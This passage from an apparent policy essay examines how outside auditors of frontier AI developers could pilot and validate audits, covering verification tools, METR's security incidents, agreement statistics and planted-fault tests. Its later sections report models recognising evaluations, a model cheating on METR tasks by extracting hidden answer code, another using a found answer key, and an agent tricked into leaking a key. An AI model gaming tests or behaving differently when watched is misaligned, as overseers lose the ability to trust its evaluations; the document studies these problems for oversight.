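*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check individual answers later. The provider publishes a hash of its model and records the probabilities the model used to choose each token. An auditor can then check a random sample of answers against those records. The records take up about a kilobyte per token, so agents producing a billion tokens a day would generate about a terabyte a day, which a large developer could easily store. But *IMMACULATE* analyzes cheating by a provider that wants to save money. A developer hiding a dangerous agent would have a stronger motive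 to cheat, and could run the agent on servers that keep no records.

Some changes leave almost no trace in any log. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would therefore combine these tools with rewards for employees who report what the company has concealed.

### What is ready to pilot

For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with existing procedures, such as embedded auditors and intensive vetting, although they doubt these could support many audits at once. Meanwhile, they recommend that companies try out proof of training, change detection for internal models, and AI systems that read sensitive documents on the company's own servers and pass on only what the auditor needs. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

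Enclaves have advanced the most since then. The only trial between a developer and an outside tester that Brundage and colleagues could cite used GPT-2. Google's pilot has since protected a commercial model. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Proof of training and internal change detection do not seem to have had a comparable public trial at a frontier developer, so early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3.

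An auditor and a developer could practice detecting changes without new hardware. The developer would set up a small internal service and, over a month, make both approved and secret changes to it, such as secretly relaxing a filter for an afternoon. They could then count how many secret changes the auditor noticed and how many harmless updates triggered an alert. If routine updates triggered dozens of alerts a day, the auditor would soon stop reading the alerts.

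### The auditor as a target

Developers also need to know that auditors can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see what it writes, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR warns them that even saying they *don't* have access to a model can reveal something. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

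METR's security measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date, not how well they work over several months.

The controls failed in March, a month after METR described them. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app, which an AI had largely written, turned off the login. According to METR (2026), an attacker got one of the agents to reveal a key to METR's account for public models and used it for three weeks, stealing usage worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its tests use so much computing and because the developer had given it free credits with no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

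In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began searching METR's public systems for weaknesses and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had included some private model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

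METR investigated both incidents with Calif, an outside security firm, and believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending. It showed its account to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes. METR deserves credit for publishing a detailed account that other auditors can learn from.

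The May incident is the more worrying one for developers because some sensitive data ended up in the wrong database even though METR had rules for keeping it separate. Auditors look for the same kind of gap between policy and practice in developers. UK AISI, a government tester, has also had to improve. On 1 October 2026, it published an update on recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

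An auditor could test its own defences before a developer hands over anything valuable. It could leave a fake key on a server and measure how long its staff take to notice that somebody has used it. It could also put an invented model's transcripts in the wrong database and see whether a routine check finds them. Enclaves would reduce the damage from a real theft, because the auditor would never hold the weights, but it would still have the model's replies. In Google's pilot, AVERI decrypted the replies so that its staff could judge them.

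## Setting pass and fail criteria for a pilot audit

A pilot audit tests the procedure only if the organisers say beforehand what result would count against it. Otherwise, both the organisers and the company can call the pilot a success, because the organisers will have learned something and the company will have cooperated to some extent. The same problem arises if an auditor tests its own security with a fake key and its staff take 30 hours to notice that somebody has used it. If the auditor sets its time limit only after seeing this result, it will be tempted to choose 48 hours so that the result counts as a pass.

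Organisers of an early pilot can usually set pass and fail limits for a few things and record the rest. Some may object that early pilots should be open-ended, because nobody knows yet how much delay or how many missed faults to expect. Any limit may therefore be arbitrary, and organisers who fear failure may choose one they are sure to meet. An open-ended pilot can be worth running, but its organisers can report only what happened, not that the procedure worked. If organisers do set limits and have to change one midway, they can publish the old limit, the new one and the reason.

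### The proposed pilot of comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a pilot with criteria set in advance. Auditors would check whether a developer's staff understand the work they are responsible for, much of which AI now writes. Nobody has yet reported results from such an audit.

People may be approving work they don't understand. In a study of 2,135 open-source AI repositories, Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the median amount of code from regular contributors nearly tripled. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may be leaving small errors to automated tools. Comment counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so the auditors would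 question people directly.

Auditors would examine one "contribution" at a time, such as a new dataset, a change to a training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. They would study it without telling the staff responsible, then call those staff at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. They would have to say if an answer relied on something they had learned since finishing the work.

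The auditors would grade five topics:

- the architecture and design
- how the software behaves
- the process, including why the team made its main decisions
- the key findings
- the analysis of the results

The first three topics require deep understanding, and the last two require good familiarity. At least one person present must be able to answer each important question, but nobody has to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can. Each topic gets a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. In the full scheme, failing an audit would stop any release that depended on the contribution until the team fixed the problem. In the pilot, the company would only have to review the problems and respond.

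Two invented cases, drafted by an AI model and edited by the researchers, illustrate the grading. In one, a team has built a program that ranks trained models and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader says the program leaves out runs that stopped early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, the team finds that the program includes those runs and fills in their missing scores with the median from completed runs. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever ranked first, and the team fails. In the other case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result, never found the cause and cannot justify leaving out the first run. The engineer passes because the audit penalises a lack of understanding, not poor scientific judgement, though another auditor could easily have failed the engineer on the same answers.

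At least two outside auditors would spend about two weeks getting to know the company and then carry out 22 audits, at roughly two a week. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the company's work on onboarding and system access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 company hours per audit.

The people running the pilot would register the outcomes to be measured before starting. Four of them have a 90% threshold. The auditors, grading separately before they confer, should agree on at least 90% of topic grades and at least 90% of judgments about whether there were minor gaps in understanding. Preparation should stay within its time budget at least 90% of the time, and at least 90% of meetings should take place within the agreed period. Three late meetings out of 22 would miss this last threshold.

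The pilot sets no threshold for how many gaps the auditors find. If they find none, the staff may understand their work well, or the audits may be bad at exposing ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not distinguish these explanations. It could show that the audits were unreliable, impractical or too expensive, but not that they missed what they were designed to detect.

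Running 22 audits doesn't solve this problem. If one contribution in ten would fail, a random sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). If the auditors recognise only half of the failures, the chance that they report at least one falls to about 68%. Even if they recognised every failure and all 22 contributions passed, as many as one in eight of the company's other contributions could plausibly still fail.

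### When 90% agreement is not enough

The agreement threshold needs more exact wording. Bodkin and colleagues want 90% agreement "in a given audit", but with only five topics, one disagreement would lower it to 80%. Applying the threshold to all 110 topic grades from the 22 audits would make more sense, and would allow 11 disagreements. The organisers should settle the wording before they see any grades.

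Even then, two auditors can often agree by chance. Suppose both ignore the meetings and each passes 90% of topics at random, with a conditional pass counted as a fail to keep the arithmetic simple. Both will pass a topic 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both will fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

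Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each auditor awards each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two auditors agree on 90% of topics and each passes 90% of them, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

If these auditors graded the same 100 topics, each would fail 10, but only five topics would fail with both. Half of the topics that one auditor failed would therefore have passed with the other, and a developer could reasonably object to stopping a release on that basis.

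The same 90% agreement can be good or worthless, depending on how many topics pass:

| Share of topics each auditor passes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 90% observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, auditors who graded at random would meet the 90% bar on average. This could easily happen in the pilot, because Bodkin and colleagues expect serious failures to be rare.

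However, kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If both auditors fail the same three of the 110 topics, kappa is 1. If each fails three but they share only two, it falls to about 0.66. Organisers should set a minimum kappa and also publish how many topics both auditors passed, how many both failed and how many they disagreed on. They could get more failures to compare by having the auditors grade recordings of staged meetings, half of which contain serious gaps.

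Perfect agreement between the auditors would show only that they apply the grading rules the same way. They prepare together and hear the same answers, so if neither had asked where the ranking program left out unfinished runs, both would probably have passed that team.

### What planted faults can prove

Organisers of a comprehension audit could plant gaps in understanding, as Anthropic planted faults in models. They could give some volunteer engineers an hour to study an AI-written program before presenting it as their own, and have others present programs they know thoroughly. The auditors would not know which engineers were in which group.

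A small number of planted faults can expose a poor audit but can't prove that an audit is good. If the auditors find 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from roughly 55% to 99.7%. A team that detects only 55% of such faults would find at least 9 out of 10 about once in 40 tries, so the organisers can't confidently rule out a mediocre team. If the auditors find only 3, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the organisers can reject a claim of 80% detection.

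To support a stronger claim, organisers need many more faults. A team that detects exactly 95% of faults has a 0.95^*n* chance of finding all *n* of them. This falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59, so organisers who want to show at least 95% detection with 95% confidence must plant 59 faults, and the auditors must find every one. Bodkin and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to choose their number of audits. Weaker claims need fewer faults:

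| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if the auditors find all | Faults needed if they may miss one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

Even a team that detects 99% of faults would fail the 59-fault test, which allows no misses, about 45% of the time. With 93 faults and one miss allowed, the same team would fail about 24% of the time. Organisers should work out beforehand the risk of passing a poor team and the risk of failing a good one.

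They also have to decide in advance how many faults to use. If they stop after nine successes in a row because the result looks good, they can report a perfect score that a tenth fault might have spoiled.

These calculations treat each fault as a separate test. Anthropic's AuditBench has 56 flawed models, which is close to 59, but only 14 different behaviours, each appearing in four models. Auditors who fail to recognise a behaviour in one model may well miss it in the other three, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 56 unrelated faults would.

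Auditor time also limits what a pilot can show. If two full-time auditors complete two comprehension audits a week, each audit takes about 40 person-hours. Auditing 59 planted gaps would take about 2,360 hours, more than twice the estimate for the whole pilot. Auditing 14 would take 560 hours, so showing 80% detection is a more realistic aim. For quicker checks, such as spotting an altered checkpoint number in a release file, organisers could have time for 59 faults or more.

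The organisers would also need clean cases to measure false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies. If the auditors raise no false alarms in 29 clean cases, the organisers can say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%.

### Other measures

Several other results could count against a pilot. The limits in this table are examples, and organisers would have to choose their own to suit the audit.

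| Measure | How to record it | A result that could count against the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | Log the date and wording of each request, and whether the company granted, narrowed or refused it | A refusal prevents the auditors from answering a main question |
| Delay before access | Count working days from the written request until the auditors can use what they asked for | More than one request in ten takes over five days |
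| Questions left unanswered | List the questions before the audit and mark each as answered, partly answered or unanswered, with the reason | More than one in five remains unanswered |
| False alarms | Include clean cases and count the findings against them | The auditors raise two or more in 30 clean cases |
| Cost | Have auditors and company staff log their hours by task, and add computing and travel | The total is more than 50% over budget |
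| Agreement with a second team | Give another team the same evidence but not the first team's conclusions | It reaches a different answer to a main question |

Auditors should log **refusals** from the first day so that they can publish them, as Transluce has promised to do. The log should have a separate category for narrowed requests, because a company could supply one day of training logs and claim to have granted a request for three months. Auditors may also leave out requests they expect the company to refuse. To show these omissions, they could list everything they would ideally see before negotiations start, then compare that list with what they eventually requested.

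The measured **delay** depends on the starting date. Transluce published its terms in mid-November and expected access in early December, a wait of about three weeks, but the wait would be longer if measured from the start of negotiations. Recording when negotiations began, when the terms were published and when access was granted would separate slow negotiation from slow delivery. In a comprehension audit, a delay can also spoil the evidence, since staff could use the time to study work they had not understood when they approved it.

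Auditors can easily lose track of **unanswered questions** if they wait until the end to list them. Apollo said in an announcement quoted by thezvi that its reports will include the questions it could not assess. The reason a question went unanswered also matters, because auditors need better access if the company refused the evidence, but may need only a longer audit or a smaller scope if they ran out of time. They should also distinguish questions they could not answer from those whose answers they could not publish. METR opened its four-company risk report by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

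The cost log should include the company's legal work, security checks and supervision of visitors. Bodkin and colleagues' estimate of 150 hours leaves out onboarding and system access, which could take longer than the meetings. Organisers should judge value by the cost per question answered rather than the cost per fault found, which would make auditing a careful company look like a waste of money.

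A second team can't simply repeat a comprehension audit, because the staff will have learned from the first meeting. It could grade a recording of that meeting instead, but this would test only its grading, since the first team chose the questions. To test its questioning, the second team could prepare its own questions from the same documents before watching the recording. The organisers could then check whether its questions covered unfinished runs, or anything else that would have exposed the gap.

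The organisers should also decide how they will respond to each kind of failure. If kappa is too low, they could rewrite the grading rules and test them on new recordings. If the auditors miss too many planted gaps, they will need better questions or more preparation, because clearer rules won't be enough. If the company allows only 8 of the 22 audits, the pilot has failed on access and provides little evidence about the auditors, even if they agree on every grade.

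## Whether a good rehearsal shows that the real audit will work

Suppose a pilot audit meets every limit its organisers set. The auditors found the planted faults, agreed with each other and received what they asked for on time. Anyone who concludes that an audit under a new law will work too is relying on four further premises:

1. The real audit will have the same access and scope as the rehearsal.
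2. A developer will behave the same way under compulsion as it did when it volunteered.
3. The faults in the rehearsal resemble the faults that matter.
4. The systems will not have changed much by the time of the real audit.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8^4). If a premise is false, the rehearsal is poor evidence on that point, but the real audit could still work, since a law might give auditors more than the volunteer did.

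### Access and scope

A developer that volunteers for an audit may give auditors access that a law would not require. Apollo can talk to some OpenAI employees, for example, but the Illinois Act does not expressly entitle an auditor to interview anyone. If Apollo's main finding began with a remark in an interview, an auditor working under the Act in 2028 might miss the same problem.

Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by recording which evidence each finding depended on, then excluding any evidence that the law doesn't guarantee access to. They could also give a second, equally skilled team only the materials that the law clearly covers. If the first team answers nine of ten questions and the second answers five, much of the pilot's success probably came from access that the developer gave voluntarily.

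Giving auditors the same access in the rehearsal and the real audit doesn't help if both examine the wrong stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking the broader access it recommends, but it is right about this case. Auditors could rehearse tests of finished models until they made no mistakes, repeat them under a law that gave them the same access, and still miss the next such attack.

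METR reached a similar limit when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning text and answers to a questionnaire. This was enough for METR to see the model cheat on tasks, but not to find out whether further training would merely teach models to evade OpenAI's monitors. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot establish this, because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

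### Volunteers and companies under compulsion

The developers that agree to a pilot are probably not typical. Brundage and colleagues want audits to reach every frontier developer, "not merely the most safety-conscious", and doubt that market pressure will be enough. They note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize business customers or even outside release. Such companies have few customers who could demand an audit. They also note that China produces many frontier systems but has much less third-party assessment.

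The resulting error can be large. Suppose four of ten developers volunteer and grant 90% of the auditors' requests, while the other six would grant only 40% if a law required audits. The auditors would report 90% from the pilots, but the average across all ten would be 60%. A company with something to hide has an extra reason to refuse a pilot, but refusing doesn't prove that a company is hiding something, since a small developer may have nobody free to supervise visitors.

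This bias matters less when most of the companies a law will cover take part. METR's four-company pilot is better evidence in this respect than a pilot with one enthusiastic volunteer. A fixed date for compulsory audits also helps because it gives reluctant companies a reason to practise, as the American accounting firms did in 2003.

Even a sincere volunteer may cooperate less once findings carry penalties. In a pilot, a company that hands over an embarrassing document can often fix the problem quietly. In a real audit, the same document may lead to a fine. Suppose disclosure would cost the company €10 million, and auditors have a 20% chance of finding the document if the company hides it. A company that cared only about money would hide it unless the additional penalty for concealment was more than €40 million, because 0.2 × (10 + 40) = 10. If the auditors' chance of finding it were 50%,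 that threshold would fall to €10 million. A regulator therefore needs to know how often auditors find hidden documents before it can set a sensible penalty, and it cannot learn this from a friendly pilot.

A voluntary evaluation may reveal little about how a developer would behave under pressure, as METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But METR had concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, so the review did not test whether OpenAI would have kept to the understanding if METR had concluded the opposite.

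Compulsion could also improve cooperation. A company that must admit auditors every year can't avoid a difficult request by declining the next invitation, and its staff may feel safer answering questions when the law requires them to. A pilot could therefore overestimate or underestimate cooperation. Organisers could study the effect of penalties in a mock inspection by paying the people playing the hosts for each planted document the inspectors miss, and fining them for each one the inspectors catch them hiding.

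Trial runs could also test whether the developer acts on bad news. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Before a trial run begins, the developer could name one decision that will depend on the result, such as whether to give an internal agent wider permissions.

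### Models that recognise tests

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A model may also have a fault in ordinary use that disappears while auditors are testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety tests proof against deception. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it.

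*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. It asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of models under test from 333 records of models in ordinary use. Each model's AUROC score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

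Small differences between these scores mean little. With a fixed set of questions, the researchers underestimated some models by up to 0.08. The models that acted as judges also tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, whether or not Claude was the judge.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute gave models opportunities to sabotage safety research and recorded how often they mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not read its private reasoning.

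A model may recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's work with a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations.

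A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats the effect on behaviour as a separate question from recognition, and warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. The most direct evidence of an effect comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, described by Vishwarupe and colleagues. A model took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being tested. In another case, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

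Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use the evaluation differential:

*ED* = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

Here *P*ₜ is how often the behaviour occurs under test conditions, and *P*ᵤ is how often it occurs in use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of real ones. If other evidence puts *ED* at −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

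Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show whether a model behaves differently in ordinary use. Suppose one model always shows a behaviour in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If auditors mix the two conditions equally and report only the average, both models score 50%. Auditors have to report the conditions separately to distinguish the models.

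A test that uncovers bad behaviour is more informative than one that finds none, because it shows that the model can behave that way, at least under the test conditions. It doesn't show how often the model would do so in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

More realistic tests help to some extent. The UK institute built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. Models could barely distinguish the results from the institute's own real use of the tool, and the best model was right 62% of the time. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, mainly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues point out that this would not spoil the test if equally sensitive real work made the model just as suspicious.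 They found no sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it would not be caught.

Auditors can also read records of what models did during real work inside the company, where there was no test to recognise. Apollo needs such records for its claim about internal use. A rehearsal that includes them is better evidence that the real audit will work than one that uses only staged tasks, though a model that knows about the company's monitors may behave carefully at work too.

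### Systems that change before the audit

Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The auditors' methods can also go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

A well-rehearsed procedure can still fail to give a robust result on a new model, as happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and it had already used the same set of tasks on other models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if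 it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

A rehearsal can still be useful after the next release. Brundage and colleagues propose checking some things more often than others. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor fast-changing software continuously. They would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed.

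Auditors could report the results of a rehearsal in the same way. The wording of a document request or the route for appealing a refusal may work for years, while a test for deception may need another trial with every new model. Organisers could keep a few planted faults in reserve and hold a short rehearsal whenever a developer releases a much more capable model. Auditors can lose personal contacts just as quickly, as METR found when Korbak, its main contact at OpenAI, lost his job.

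### Objections to voluntary pilots

#### Weak terms may become normal

Some critics think voluntary pilots may do harm even if the auditors learn from them. OpenAI told NPR that it would share what it learns "to help establish best practices" for embedded assessments across the industry. If other developers copy its first contracts, they may tell an auditor who asks to publish findings about internal models that this is not standard practice.

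Mother Jones objects that OpenAI and its assessors describe their work as a route to "shared standards" when the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. Brundage and colleagues support pilots but warn that standardisation should not lock in immature practices.

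Nathan Calvin, who has called for new AI regulation, is more favourable. He considers METR's assignment extremely narrow, but thinks the pilots are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards better ones. This reply is persuasive only if somebody can check whether better pilots follow. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 will be an early test. Assessors could make progress easier to check by giving each restriction an end date and stating which ones they accepted only for the pilot.

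#### Lawmakers may wait

A government that would rather not regulate could point to voluntary assessments as evidence that it doesn't need to. Assessors have warned against relying on their work this way. Transluce states that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public accountability and oversight. METR wrote that the public should not treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues see voluntary pressure as a stopgap that will eventually reach its limits.

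None of them claims that a pilot has delayed a law, and there is some evidence of the opposite. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, after METR had completed its four-company pilot. In November, METR's assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Neither case shows that pilots cause laws, but voluntary work can give lawmakers evidence of a problem as well as an excuse to wait. Lawmakers have less of an excuse if assessors state prominently which legal powers they lacked, as METR did.

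#### Developers may learn how to pass

Brundage and colleagues worry about "teaching to the test", in which a company that has seen the auditors' tests trains its models to do well on them. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that people who must meet a target tend to pursue it instead of the purpose behind it. A developer that has been through three pilots will know which logs the auditors open first, and a dishonest one could make sure those logs show nothing wrong.

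Some of this learning is desirable. If developers discover that auditors will ask for a record linking the tested checkpoint to the released model, more of them will keep one. Auditors can publish their procedure while keeping secret the test questions, the dates they will sample and the employees they will choose. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view the auditors' test material or train on it without consent. Auditors could also add canary data, distinctive markers that help them detect later whether a model was trained on the material.

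#### Auditors need time to learn

The general reply to all three objections is that nobody can produce procedures and trained staff on the day a law takes effect. Brundage and colleagues expect an effective audit system to take time to build, and want auditors to be trained and accredited in the meantime. METR supports "prototyping the mechanics" of outside evaluation before a formal oversight relationship adds friction.

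If a pilot takes four months, as Apollo's will, and its organisers need two more to write it up and revise the procedure, they can complete only two rounds before the Illinois deadline in January 2028. The American missile inspectors managed with less time, but a treaty had already spelled out their rights.

This is a good reason to rehearse, but not to accept whatever terms a developer offers. Auditors can hold tabletop exercises and dry runs without a developer's permission, and can decline a pilot if its restrictions would prevent them from learning anything useful.

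### Reading a failed rehearsal

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a failed rehearsal too. A developer may withhold evidence the auditors needed and then announce that audits don't work. Supporters of audits may blame poor access for every failure, which would make it impossible to test their view that audits work.

Suppose auditors approve the safety claim of the fictional Larkfield, which tested one checkpoint and released another. The organisers could look for the cause in this order:

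1. They read the log of requests. If the auditors asked for the record linking the two versions and Larkfield refused, the auditors lacked access. If they never asked, the procedure has a gap.
2. They show the right answer to an expert who did not take part. If the expert can find it in the evidence that the auditors had, the auditors overlooked it. If not, greater skill would not have helped.
3. They set up a dry run with new faults of similar difficulty and give the same team full access.
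4. They repeat the dry run with full access, a different team and a revised procedure.

The table gives three invented sets of results from such trials, each with 20 planted faults.

| Trial | Access was the main problem | Skill or procedure was the main problem | No method tried so far works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, the pilot's access | 4 found | 4 found | 4 found |
| Same team, full access | 15 found | 5 found | 5 found |
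| New team and procedure, full access | 16 found | 14 found | 5 found |

In the middle column, the organisers would still have to change the team and the procedure one at a time to learn which was at fault. They should also say before the trials how much access counts as "full". Otherwise, a supporter of audits could respond to the last column by asking for even more access.

Real failures have had different causes. The automated auditor in AuditBench had a strong hint of cheating but overlooked it, so it needed more skill. The tests of finished models that Apollo criticises had the wrong scope and came too late. If Apollo's own pilot ends without a conclusion because OpenAI withheld records, that will be evidence about OpenAI's terms, not about whether auditors can detect subversion.

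Vishwarupe and colleagues give two reasons why auditors may be unable to compare a model's behaviour in tests and in use. Sometimes auditors lack access, tools or enough queries, and a better-equipped team could succeed. The harder case is a task that exists only as a test, such as a scenario custom-built for a red team. There is no ordinary use to compare it with, so more access would not show how the model behaves in real life.

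Such a result would count against using audits to answer that question, but auditors could still check whether a developer ran its tests, followed its release rules or protected its weights. For the question auditors can't answer, lawmakers would need a rule that works whatever the answer is, such as requiring a person to approve certain actions by internal agents.
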